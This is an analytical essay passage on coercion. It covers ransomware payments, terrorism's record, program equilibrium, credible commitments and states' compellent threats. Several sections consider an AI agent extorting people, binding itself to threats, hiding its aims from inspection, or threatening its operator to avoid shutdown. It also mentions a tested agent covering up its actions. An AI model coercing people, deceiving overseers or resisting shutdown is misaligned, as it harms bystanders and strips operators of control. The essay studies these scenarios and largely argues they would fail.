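Suppose, with invented numbers, that either losing the files or seeing them published would cost a company $1 million. A decryption key cuts the chance of losing the files from 90 to 30 percent, so it is worth $600,000. A promise to delete the data cuts the chance of publication only from 90 to 70 percent, so it is worth $200,000. If the criminals ask for $300,000 in each case, the company should pay for the key but not for deletion, even though the demand and the motive are the same.

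Real companies do not follow this pattern consistently. Among Coveware's cases in April to June 2026, 15 percent of victims who had suffered only data theft paid, compared with 19 percent of all victims. In the last quarter of 2025, the data-theft-only victims paid more often, at 25 percent compared with 20 percent overall. Decryption keys are also less reliable than the example assumes. Veeam reports that, of the organizations that paid, only 10 percent recovered more than 90 percent of their data and 69 percent were attacked more than once.

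Payment rates have also fallen for reasons unrelated to broken promises. Veeam attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to failed backups. A company with better backups loses less when its data is encrypted, so it may refuse to pay without considering whether the criminals would keep their word.

#### Bystanders who matter to the company

Threats to expose other people's data can still bring in very large sums. The average payment in Coveware's cases rose to $1.9 million in April to June 2026, mainly because a group called Silent Ransom threatened to publish sensitive legal records stolen from prominent law firms. The median was only $150,000. A law firm depends on keeping its clients' secrets, so it cares a great deal about harm to them, even if it doubts that paying will protect them.

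Criminals sometimes contact a company's clients so that the clients will press it to pay. Coveware has seen cases in which a larger client helped fund the ransom. Such a client is more than a bystander, because it helps decide whether the criminals get their money.

Attacks on a victim's own operations can also endanger bystanders. Veeam cites research that found death rates 35 to 41 percent higher when ransomware hit hospitals. According to Sophos, 72 percent of state and local government organizations paid the ransom, more than in any other sector. They may pay more often because people need their services, though they may also have weaker backups.

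### Tactic or demand

The size of terrorists' demands explains part of why they have failed. Governments bargain over money and prisoners more readily than over policy, and people have paid ransoms to groups that almost certainly wanted much more than money. But the tactic matters too. In Abrahms's experiment, people trusted the group less when it killed the hostages, even though its demand was the same. His 2012 comparison of campaigns also suggested that the tactic matters after controlling for the scale of the demands.

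Researchers disagree about whether violence against civilians works. An analysis on the political science site Good Authority found that it helps rebel groups achieve their military or political objectives. Some of that benefit may come from controlling people and territory, as in Thomas's study.

Kidnapping and ransomware suggest that a target can concede with less trust than Abrahms's theory requires. A family can pay a kidnapper who it thinks would rob it again, provided that it expects to get its child back and can bear the risk of another demand. But even if a company knows that a criminal wants only money, it can still refuse to pay because it has no way to check that the criminal has deleted its data. Terrorist campaigns are at a disadvantage because they usually demand something large, and the government learns only over months or years whether the attacks have stopped for good.

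### An AI agent with one small demand

An AI agent that threatened people could privately demand one limited thing, such as a fixed sum or a single decision, before it had hurt anyone. That would be closer to kidnapping than to a bombing campaign. The target would know what compliance required, and would have no deaths from which to infer that the agent wanted destruction.

The target would still have to guess what the agent wanted next. The Madrid case suggests that people fall back on what they already believe, and many people who have heard warnings about AI have heard that it might try to take control. To them, a threat from an AI agent would look like the start of that attempt. Bush's remark about the anthrax attacks shows that people can readily attribute a sweeping aim to an attacker they know nothing about.

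A small probability of a very large loss could make the target refuse. In the earlier example of a believable coercer, the harm to bystanders was 10, and the target refused once F rose above 6. If the target puts the loss from an AI takeover at 100, F would exceed 6 when conceding raised the probability of a takeover by more than six percentage points. Only the increase counts, because an agent that wants control will presumably pursue it whether or not the target concedes. Paying $10,000 might raise the risk very little, but giving the agent unrestricted access to a data center might raise it a lot.

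An agent whose demands really were limited would have trouble convincing targets of this, because most things it might want, such as money or computing power, would also help it take control. Even if it asked only not to be shut down, it could make another demand later. Demanding that the target publish a document or give money to a named charity would help it much less. But if the target complied, the agent and any others that found out would learn that the target gives in under pressure, which is useful in itself.

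#### Opening its goals to inspection

An AI agent might also let the target examine its goals. Militants can't do this, because nobody can read their minds to check that they want only independence. To be convinced, the target would need a method it trusted for reading an AI system's goals, and evidence that the system it was examining was the one making the threat. The agent would also risk being shut down by a target that had enough access to examine it.

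Even if a target inspected an agent and learned its goal, the target might not know whether the agent's demands would stay limited, because more resources help with almost any goal. An agent that only wanted to keep one program running might still ask for more and more hardware in case the first failed. The target would also have to know how the agent planned to reach its goal and whether those plans might change.

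The agent could also try to hide its real aims. One agent in the AI Security Institute's test tried to cover up what it had done, though this is weak evidence of whether an agent could fool an inspection of its internal workings. But a target that knew of such cases would have good reason to discount whatever a threatening agent chose to show it.

#### Power and track record

Greater power may make the problem worse. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power makes a coercer's threats more credible and its assurances less so, and supports this with a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. If the same is true of AI agents, the strength that is central to the coercer view would raise both p and q. An agent that raised p from 50 to 95 percent would gain nothing if q also rose from 40 to 85 percent, because the target would still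 expect conceding to reduce the chance of harm by only ten percentage points.

The article concludes that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. A new AI agent would have none, much like the individuals and small groups that carried out 17 percent of the attacks in Coveware's cases from April to June 2026. Veeam advises victims to be especially cautious with these attackers because they have less of a record. Copies of the same AI model might build a shared record faster, since a promise kept by one copy would be some evidence about the others. But a broken promise would count against all of them, including copies whose demands really were limited.

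## Whether an AI could make both its threat and its promise credible

A target can be sure that a coercer wants only one small thing and still refuse, because it doubts that the coercer will act as announced. To give in, it has to believe both that harm will follow a refusal and that harm won't follow a concession (a high p and a low q in the rule for when a target gives in). According to the coercer view, AI agents could achieve both through *precommitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a later action so that one can't back out when it goes against one's interests.

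### The threat as a game

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target loses 4 and the coercer gains 4 if the target meets the demand. If the coercer carries out its threat instead, it loses 1 and harms bystanders. The target cares about the bystanders and counts that harm as a loss of 10.

| What happens | Target | Coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes, no harm follows | −4 | +4 |
| Target refuses, coercer backs down | 0 | 0 |
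| Target refuses, coercer carries out the threat | −10 | −1 |

As in Clifton's game, a coercer that can still back out will do so. Here it backs out to avoid losing 1, and a target that foresees this will refuse. Threatening a greater harm, even 1,000, wouldn't help, because the coercer would still prefer to back down.

The coercer does better if it cannot back down after a refusal, because the target then concedes to avoid the larger loss, and the coercer gains 4 without hurting anyone.

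If the target fully trusts the promise, it should concede when it thinks the coercer is more than 40 percent likely to act after a refusal. If it doubts the promise, it should concede only when the chance of the coercer acting after a refusal (p) exceeds the chance of it acting after a concession (q) by more than 40 percentage points.

Many coercers have a reason to carry out their threats even if nothing forces them to. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, doing so makes their later threats more believable. If that benefit outweighed what the coercer would lose by acting, it would act after a refusal anyway. A group that has already bombed a market may therefore have little trouble convincing people that it will do so again. An AI agent could make its threats believable without a first attack by binding itself to carry them out.

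### Ways an AI could bind itself

The coercer needs a conditional commitment, because if the harm were certain, the target in the game would lose less by refusing (10) than by conceding (14). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes conditional commitments as much more powerful than unconditional ones because they can support precise promises or threats. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Schelling argued as early as 1956 that a bargainer could benefit by committing to a conditional choice.

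#### Programs that read each other

Computer programs offer a way to make such a commitment visible. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each write a program to play for them. Each program can follow instructions and also read the other program as a text file. For the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted not to cooperate, his solution is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, and otherwise doesn't.

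If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program does not cooperate, which leaves that first player worse off than if both had cooperated. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Ordinary players who meet only once cannot reach this outcome, because neither can see what the other will do.

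Tennenholtz also proved that if an outcome gives each player at least as much as it would get if the others did their best to hold its payoff down, some set of programs will produce that outcome as an equilibrium. This works because each program can punish any player who submits the wrong text.

In the threat game, this result implies that readable code makes extortion between programs possible but not inevitable. The coercer can hold the target to a loss of 10, and the target can hold the coercer to zero by refusing. Programs could therefore sustain an outcome in which the target pays 4, but they could also sustain one in which the coercer makes no threat and the target pays nothing.

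Matching texts exactly is also fragile, since two programs that do the same thing may differ by a comma. Researchers have since designed programs that look for proofs instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Earlier researchers proved that two copies of DupocBot will both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

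A target could use the same method on a threat. Its program would concede only if it could prove both that harm follows a refusal and that no harm follows a concession. This precaution gives the coercer a reason to supply the proof, while a target that couldn't read code would be harder to convince. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research that similarly found that letting agents simulate each other can help them cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also enable new threats that leave them worse off.

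#### Handing over the decision

A coercer can also give the decision to a system that nobody can stop. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. An enemy therefore could not count on the surviving Soviets deciding that retaliation was pointless. Hammond and colleagues add that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people who want to be believed a reason to remove humans from the decision.

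Whether automation makes targets give way is an empirical question. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) hypothesizes that people will be more willing to back down when an automated launch system backs a nuclear threat. It also predicts that such threats will make people feel more threatened and more supportive of military spending. If both predictions are right, the automation that makes a threat believable would also strengthen the target's desire to arm itself.

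Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". A buyer and a seller who don't trust each other can trade if a program guarantees that payment and delivery happen together, and an extortionist could use the same kind of guarantee. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts a market for such tools because they make agreements easier. Banning them altogether would therefore give up much of their benefit. Hammond and colleagues instead suggest limiting which commitments AI systems can make and where.

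### Prediction and moving first

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports a counterintuitive argument that the party worse at prediction benefits, because only its commitments are visible to the other side. By this argument, an AI agent that predicted people better than they predicted it might be at a disadvantage in threatening them.

Suppose an AI can predict a mayor perfectly, but the mayor cannot inspect the AI. If the mayor firmly decides to refuse all threats, the AI knows this, expects to lose 1 by threatening, and leaves the mayor alone. If the AI binds itself to carry out a threat, the mayor cannot know this and still refuses, so the mayor has in effect moved first, although neither has said anything.

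The argument assumes that the mayor is truly committed. If a mayor sincerely intended to refuse but would give in once children were in danger, a perfect predictor would know it. People can't rewrite their own motives, so most may be unable to use the advantage. Still, the argument weakens the coercer view, because being better at predicting people doesn't make an AI's own threats believable. To influence the mayor, the AI would have to let others see what it was going to do.

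An AI might also keep its threats because of how it makes decisions, without any outside device. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each act by what that act would cause. Once a target has refused, carrying out the threat causes a loss of 1, so the agent would back down. Baumann suggests that targets could ignore threats from such agents. Other decision theories take into account how an agent's choice is connected to what others predict about it. An agent that followed one of these might carry out a threat even at a loss, because being predictably willing to do so wins concessions. But the same reasoning can favor refusing, since others have less reason to threaten a target that predictably refuses.

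### Whether the target could check the commitment

In Tennenholtz's model, both players give their programs to one computer, which runs them, so each player knows that the code they read is the code that runs. A threatening agent would probably run on machines the target doesn't control, so it could show the target one program and run another. Even in Tennenholtz's model, the computer only determines which actions the programs choose, and someone or something else may have to carry them out.

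Cryptography might close part of this gap. Hammond and colleagues mention methods for proving which model performed a computation, which could expose an operator who claims to run one model while using another. But proof that a model wrote the threat would not show that the same model would still control the harm after a refusal.

The code itself may also reveal very little. Tennenholtz's program makes one comparison, so anyone can see what it will do. An AI system learns its behavior in training, and Goldstein points out that such systems are hard to interpret and can act in surprising ways outside the conditions in which people tested them. A real refusal, with bystanders at risk, could easily fall outside those conditions. The problem is worse for a human official, who would have to rely on experts to inspect the system as the deadline approached. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other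 Players* (2023) notes that most research on program equilibrium assumes that reading the other side's code takes no time or effort.

Duclaux and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that each side can read the other's exact program. They observe that an agent may be able to query another model without seeing its inner workings, or may know only which company made that model. In their model of partial transparency, a program has to act on a belief about which program it faces.

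A genuine commitment can fail if the target can only guess whether it is real. Suppose the target thinks that three in ten threats like this one are real and the rest are bluffs. It then expects to lose 3 on average if it refuses and 4 if it concedes, so it refuses. If this threat is real, the coercer loses 1 and the bystanders suffer, even though the coercer had bound itself as the theory recommends.

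### Whether the commitment would last

A commitment that a target can verify today may no longer hold when the agent is due to carry it out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that if the commitment consists of a change to an agent's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the user can still shut the agent down. A target that knew who ran the agent could refuse the demand and ask the operator to intervene. The AI Security Institute cut off its own agents within an hour of the first alert, so a threat with a deadline of several days would give a willing operator plenty of time.

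Model updates are a less obvious problem for the coercer. A developer who replaces a model may not know what the old one had committed to, and has no reason to preserve a threat. The later the harm is due, the more chances someone has to undo the commitment. Baumann makes the related point that when a threat can't be carried out until long after the conflict, the coercer can't show its commitment by carrying out part of it early.

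*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that smart contracts could be more reliable in the short term. These are programs on a blockchain, a shared public record, where the other party can check what they will do. They work well for payments that depend on conditions recorded on the blockchain. But a contract cannot directly detect whether a government has released a prisoner, so someone would have to report it, and the target would have to trust whoever reported it.

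An agent could avoid many of these problems if no owner, developer or court could reach it. But then no one could stop the harm if the agent broke its promise, so the independence that raised p could also raise q.

### The assurance dilemma

In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) uses the term *assurance dilemma* for the problem that when coercers make a threat more credible, they make their promise not to punish if the target complies less credible. A coercer could reassure its target by giving up its means of punishment, but then it would have nothing to threaten with.

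Pauly distinguishes the short-term fear that punishment will follow despite compliance from the long-term fear that the coercer will return later. A conditional program could help with the short-term fear. The instruction "harm if refused, otherwise do nothing" contains both the threat and the promise, so a target that can verify one can probably verify the other.

The long-term promise not to return with new demands is much harder to put into a program than the threat. The threat requires the coercer to guarantee one act under one condition, but the promise requires it to rule out every later demand, including those it hasn't thought of and those made by its copies, successors or operator. A program that calls off this harm doesn't control what a different program does later.

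In the game, a target that expects three demands of the same size would pay 12 in total if it met them all, which is more than the 10 it would lose by refusing the first. Assuming that no more demands would follow a refusal, it should refuse at once, even if the threat is binding and each payment reliably prevents the harm. If it expects only two demands, it would pay 8 in total and should concede.

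Pauly gives relatively little attention to the target's long-term fear of further demands, because a target may accept that risk if conceding brings immediate relief. Families who pay kidnappers make that choice. The fear should matter more when the coercer can repeat its demand with little effort, as software can.

#### Punishment the coercer did not intend

Even a sincere coercer may end up punishing a target that has complied. In 1757 British commanders at Fort William Henry agreed on surrender terms with the French general Montcalm. France's Native allies had traveled hundreds of miles for plunder, and the terms denied it to them. The allies attacked the retreating British columns and caused dozens of casualties. Pauly attributes the attack to the French losing control of their coalition, not to a planned deception.

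An AI agent that works alone has no allies to restrain, but other agents may have access to the same means of harm, or may learn that the target gives in to threats. The agent's operator could also undermine a deal. A target would want to know that it was bargaining with whoever could call off the harm, and a message from an agent of unknown ownership would be poor evidence of that.

A party that keeps its side of a deal can also lose the concession it won because of a separate dispute. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for the release of five detainees. Iran released them, and the money moved to Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

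A concession may even change what the coercer wants, by revealing what the target has or how much it will give up. According to Pauly, coercers sometimes cannot know their own future preferences, so they can't honestly guarantee them. An AI might have an advantage over human coercers here, because it could in principle fix in advance how it would respond to anything it learned. But the target would again have to believe that nobody would change the program afterwards.

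Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand, controlling potential spoilers, and telling the target what the coercer already knows. An agent with one demand and one threatened harm would easily satisfy the first recommendation. It would find controlling spoilers the most difficult, since they would include other agents and people who had made no commitment.

#### Promises without a binding device

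Coercers have sometimes won concessions with promises that nothing enforced. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, cites research in Russian archives which found that the Soviet leader Khrushchev was preparing to accept that promise even without the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could not be certain that a later president would keep the promise, but a target will gamble on an uncertain promise if the alternative is bad enough.

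The same chapter describes the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941 as a case in which assurance failed. When Japan offered concessions that August, President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions, and in November he added ten more demands. Given these demands, Japan's leaders concluded that no concession would end the embargo, and they went to war against a much stronger country. Pauly acknowledges that they had other motives too.

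A coercer may be able to strengthen its promise without weakening its threat by building a record of restraint. In the survey experiment from *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, 1,028 Americans considered the dispute with China. Half read that China had kept to an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and the other half read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read about China's restraint had more faith in its promise, found its threat no less convincing, and were about 13 percent less willing to resist. But to build such a record, a new AI agent would first need targets willing to give in.

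### When the coercer keeps getting stronger

A record of restraint is also less reassuring if the coercer's situation is changing. Goldstein bases his argument about AI and humanity on a model in which two sides can either agree on how to divide some resources or fight over them, which destroys part of the resources. If they bargain only once, both can do better by agreeing, provided they have similar views about who would win. But if there are two rounds and power shifts between them, agreement may become impossible.

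Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of winning a war against AI systems today but only a 10 percent chance later, and war destroys a fifth of the resources. The winner of a war today keeps what remains in both rounds, today and later. If humanity fights now, it can expect 72 percent of the original resources in each round, or 1.44 in total. If it makes peace, it could get at most everything today, worth 1, and could count on only the 8 percent later that it would expect from fighting then, for a total of 1.08. Humanity therefore fights, although war wastes resources that the two sides could have shared.

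A sincere promise from the AI systems wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift in power: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help improve themselves. Sudden gains are especially dangerous because they leave the weaker side little time to adjust. If power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to keep renegotiating without a war.

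A target facing a single threatening agent could reason the same way. If it can shut the agent down this year but perhaps not next year, even a demand it could meet may be a good reason to act immediately. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival grew stronger.

Some bargains would themselves shift bargaining power. If people let an AI system improve itself a little, it will have slightly more bargaining power next time. An off-switch would also shift power, since an AI that accepted one would become weaker and people who gave one up would become more exposed. To make its promise believable, a coercer might have to accept limits that would also make its threat easier to defeat.

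Goldstein writes about AI systems as a group, but an individual agent might not grow stronger relative to its targets. While an agent with fixed abilities waited for an answer, developers could release better models and its target could use them for defense. The agent would then be less able to return with a larger demand, but the target would also have a good reason to delay. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities would make long-term promises easier to believe. People would have to enforce the cap, though, because an agent's promise to stop improving would itself be hard to believe.

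### Races to commit

Targets can also bind themselves to refuse, so the outcome depends on who is bound and whether the other side finds out in time.

| Who is bound | What happens | Target | Coercer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Target refuses, coercer backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Coercer only | Target concedes | −4 | +4 |
| Target only | Coercer makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Target refuses, harm follows | −10 | −1 |

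Each side wants to commit before the other does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* uses the familiar example of two drivers heading toward each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve. The trick fails if both drivers do this at the same moment. Hammond and colleagues mention the risk that AI agents could enter such a "commitment race", a term they take from a 2019 article by Kokotajlo, and make commitments that cannot both be kept without conflict.

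In a race to commit first, an agent that waits to study the other side may find that the other side has already made a commitment it cannot reverse, and then the agent can only give way or accept a disaster. It therefore has a reason to commit before it knows who the other side is, what they value, or whether they can comply. Software could make such decisions much faster than people could review them.

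Commitment races between AI agents are so far a theoretical concern. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents with the power to make commitments were not yet widespread. The difficulty of verifying commitments may also slow a race, since an agent gains little by committing first if the other side can't tell. But an agent might wrongly believe that its commitment was visible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research on program games has concentrated on players who reach an equilibrium, and instead studies players who may be wrong about each other's programs and fail to coordinate. A coercer and a target with such mistaken beliefs could both commit and end up in the last row of the table.

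### When a binding threat misfires

If the target does not comply with a binding threat, the bystanders suffer and nobody gains. The coercer would then prefer to back down but has made that impossible. Even a reasonable target may not comply, because it never received the message, cannot do what the coercer wants, or is protecting itself against future demands.

A coercer that loses little when a target refuses can profit from making threats even if most of them misfire. In the game, a bound coercer gains 4 from a concession and loses 1 from a refusal, so it profits on average if more than one target in five gives in. Suppose it threatens a hundred targets and 25 concede. It gains 100 from those concessions and loses 75 from the refusals, for a profit of 25. The targets lose 850 between them, and bystanders are harmed in 75 cases.

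The device may also harm people after the target complies. Its program has to recognize a concession, and it might miss one if the target pays a day late or sends slightly the wrong amount. If a device caused harm after one concession in ten and failed to act after one refusal in ten, the target in the game should still concede, because conceding would cut the chance of harm from 90 to 10 percent. The coercion would succeed, but bystanders would still be harmed in a tenth of the cases where the target conceded.

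False alarms are another danger of automated commitments. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a mistaken signal in a nuclear submarine's warning system. They also warn that, in a network of agents, a few commitments could trigger others and cause far more damage than anyone intended.

Keeping a person in charge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In 2003 an automated American missile defense system in Iraq shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. But that flexibility weakens a coercer's threat, because a target has less reason to give in if it knows the coercer can call off the harm after a refusal.

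## How much of terrorism's failure was weakness

A target that believes both the threat and the promise may still refuse because the threatened harm is too small. Many people explain terrorism's failures this way. Militants can bomb a train, but they can rarely do enough damage to make a government prefer losing a province, and soldiers and police hunt them between attacks. The coercer view relies on this explanation, which implies that an AI agent able to do far more harm would win far more.

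If weakness explains why terrorism has failed, terrorists should be weaker than rebels who avoid terrorism, and states with bombers and nuclear weapons should usually get what they demand. Political scientists have tested both predictions and found little support for either.

### Whether terrorists are weaker than other rebels

Scholars have long called terrorism a weapon of the weak. Young's *Weapon of the Weak?* quotes Martha Crenshaw, who in 1981 called the phrase "hackneyed but apt" and thought terrorism was a logical choice when a government was much more powerful than its challengers. If mainly weak groups choose terrorism, their weakness might explain its poor record.

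In *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, Fortna (2023) tested this on rebel groups in civil wars. She counted only deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as bombing a bus or a public market. These are easier to carry out than assassinations or attacks on soldiers, so a weak group should find them especially attractive. She left out violence meant to stop civilians from helping the enemy, because almost all rebels use it.

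*Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, Fortna's summary of the study, reports that none of her many measures of weakness had a consistent relationship with terrorism across rebel groups from 1970 to 2013. Fighting capacity, control of territory and the strength of the state made no clear difference. Rebels on the verge of defeat may have used terrorism less than others. The few groups at least as strong as the government they fought seemed to use it less, but very weak groups used it no more than moderately weak ones. In ethnic conflicts, groups with little popular support killed more people in terrorist attacks, though they didn't attack more often. The Tamil Tigers, the only rebels in recent decades with air and naval forces, were notorious for terrorism.

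If terrorists are not weaker than other rebels, weakness can't explain why they do worse. Fortna's 2015 study supports this conclusion, since rebels who used terrorism fared worse even after she controlled for their strength. But weakness may explain why rebels of all kinds do so badly. Even those who avoided terrorism had only about a 10 percent chance of winning or reaching an agreement, and terrorism seems to have eliminated most of that small chance for the others.

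Almost all the rebels in Fortna's data were weaker than their governments, so the data can't show how a coercer far more powerful than any militant group would fare. States' records of coercion are more useful for that.

### What bombing civilians achieved

States have often attacked enemy cities to make a government change its policy. Robert Pape, whose count of suicide campaigns put terrorism's success rate at about half, is much more skeptical of bombing. *Bombing to Win* (1996), his study of every strategic air campaign from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, argues that coercive bombing succeeds by attacking the enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. His *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) puts the number of campaigns at 40 and concludes that punishing civilians is "rarely, if ever, effective".

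From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it end the insurgency in South Vietnam, and failed. A similar campaign in 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, but it got the North to negotiate and halted its military operations against the South for several years. By then the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could defeat. Pape calls this *denial*, in which the target concedes because it no longer expects to get what it is fighting for.

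Pape accepts one possible exception in the past century to his conclusion that punishment fails. In 1999 Serbia gave up control of Kosovo after NATO bombing killed about 500 Serb civilians and damaged the economy. He thinks the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, feared the bombing less than a ground invasion, for which NATO was widening roads and deploying more than 35,000 combat troops. Pape also concludes that punishment did not work against Japan in 1945, one of the cases he studied most closely, though many people see the atomic bombs as its clearest success.

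More accurate weapons don't seem to have made punishment more effective. According to Pape, air forces could already destroy political and economic targets by dropping large numbers of ordinary bombs. Precision mainly helped them hit tanks, supply trucks and command posts, which made denial easier.

His critics think he defined the problem too narrowly. War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes the air power theorist John Warden's objection that many conflicts are about more than territory. If a government is fighting over something else, defeating its army in the field may matter less.

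In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Horowitz and Reiter (2001) tested similar ideas on all attempts to coerce states through air power from 1917 to 1999. Using a statistical model that held other factors constant, they found that coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians had no effect. Whether the target was a democracy also made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that frightened voters make governments concede, because democratic leaders depend most on voters.

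There were only 53 attempts, so the model could have missed a modest effect. But the sample would include a threat that worked before any bombs fell, which a list of bombing campaigns would miss. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), Horowitz and Reiter counted a success when the target complied without being attacked or yielded soon after an attack. They found 19 successes, or 36 percent.

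### How often powerful states get their way

Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another act to change something and threatened military force if it refused. It excludes threats made during a war and threats to rebels and terrorists. Targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41 percent.

That is almost six times the 7 percent that Abrahms found for terrorist groups, but states and terrorists made different demands. Most of the terrorists' objectives were maximalist, while only 11 percent of the states' threats included a demand for a change of leader or regime, and 59 percent involved territory. Terrorist groups achieved three of their eight territorial objectives, or 38 percent, close to the states' rate. Eight cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that the size of the demand may explain more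 of the gap than the strength of the coercer.

Among states, the stronger ones did worse.

| Coercer's position | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers | 162 | 50.0% |
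| Did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme test of whether the power to hurt bystanders wins concessions, because a single one can kill more people than any terrorist group has. Nuclear states succeeded in coercing opponents without such weapons in only six cases, and Sechser thinks only one of those, the Soviet warning to France during the 1956 Suez crisis, plausibly involved a nuclear threat. His later work with Matthew Fuhrmann also found that coercers with a nuclear advantage tend to fail more often.

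These comparisons are simple, and Sechser warns that they can't replace an analysis that controls for other differences. Nuclear advantages have existed only since 1945, so they played no part in the many threats of the 1930s, when Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union threatened their neighbors. A change in how states behaved after 1945 could therefore look like an effect of nuclear weapons. Sechser also cites Beardsley and Asal (2009), who found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often.

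A critic on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, objects that the dataset makes military weakness look like "a key asset in coercive diplomacy". In the same data, threats also succeed more often against states with nuclear weapons than against states without them. The critic takes these results as a sign that the data are flawed. The data may instead be accurate, and weak and strong states may make threats in different circumstances.

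The last two rows of the table give more support to the coercer view. Threats succeeded four times as often when the coercer showed its forces. The states that showed their forces may also have been the ones that cared most about the outcome, which could explain some of their success. Still, an AI agent that could demonstrate its abilities without hurting anyone might get a similar benefit.

#### Threats that ask the target to do nothing

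All of Sechser's cases are compellent threats, but an AI agent might make a threat only to keep its operator from shutting it down. That would be a deterrent threat, because the operator could comply by leaving things as they are. Sechser cites two studies of threats made to protect another state from attack, which put the success rate at 59 and 50 percent. The higher figure comes from Paul Huth's study, which also found that success became more likely as the coercer's military capabilities grew.

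So strength may help a coercer more in keeping what it has than in gaining something new. Sechser considers the comparison tentative, partly because deterrence is hard to observe. If nobody attacks after a warning, the warning may have worked, or nobody may have intended to attack. The same uncertainty might apply to an AI agent that threatened its operator, since some of its apparent successes could be cases where the operator had no plan to turn it off.

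### Why a strong coercer can fail

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser uses a model to explain how more power could lead to more failed threats. In the model, a coercer demands part of something the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight a war in which both suffer losses and the winner takes everything.

When the coercer knows the most the target would concede, it demands exactly that, and the target accepts without a war. A stronger coercer demands a larger share, but its demand is no more likely to succeed than a weaker coercer's smaller one.

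Threats can fail when the coercer has to guess how much war would harm the target. Suppose the target is either tough, so war would do it little harm, or timid, so war would do it a lot. The coercer can make a safe demand that both kinds of target would accept, or a bold demand that only a timid one would accept. In this invented example, the disputed item is worth 100, and the coercer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the target is tough.

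| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 40% | 70% |
| What war costs the coercer | 20 | 5 |
| What war costs a tough target | 5 | 10 |
| What war costs a timid target | 15 | 30 |
| Safe demand, which always succeeds | 45 | 80 |
| Bold demand | 55 | 100 |
| Average gain from the bold demand | 41 | 86 |

The weaker coercer would gain 45 from the safe demand and only 41 on average from the bold one, so it makes the safe demand and its threat always works. The stronger coercer would gain 80 from the safe demand and 86 on average from the bold one, so it makes the bold demand. Its threat fails 40 percent of the time, but on average it still gains almost twice as much as the weaker coercer.

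#### The fear that the coercer will return

Sechser then adds the possibility of a second dispute. A timid target that accepts a bold demand reveals that it is timid, so the coercer can make another next time. The target can pass for a tough one by refusing, but then it has to fight a war.

The possibility of another demand hurts a stronger coercer more than a weaker one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a second dispute over an equally valuable item. If the target has shown that it is timid, the stronger coercer will demand 100 instead of 80 next time. The target expects to lose an extra 10 on average, so it will now refuse any first demand above 90, though it would have given up everything in a single dispute. Against the weaker coercer, the gap between the two demands is only 10, so the highest first demand the target will accept falls by only 5, from 55 to 50.

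In the model, the coercer foresees this and asks for less. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that powerful states often ask for too much. They underestimate how much conceding would hurt a target's reputation, and don't compensate with smaller demands or side payments.

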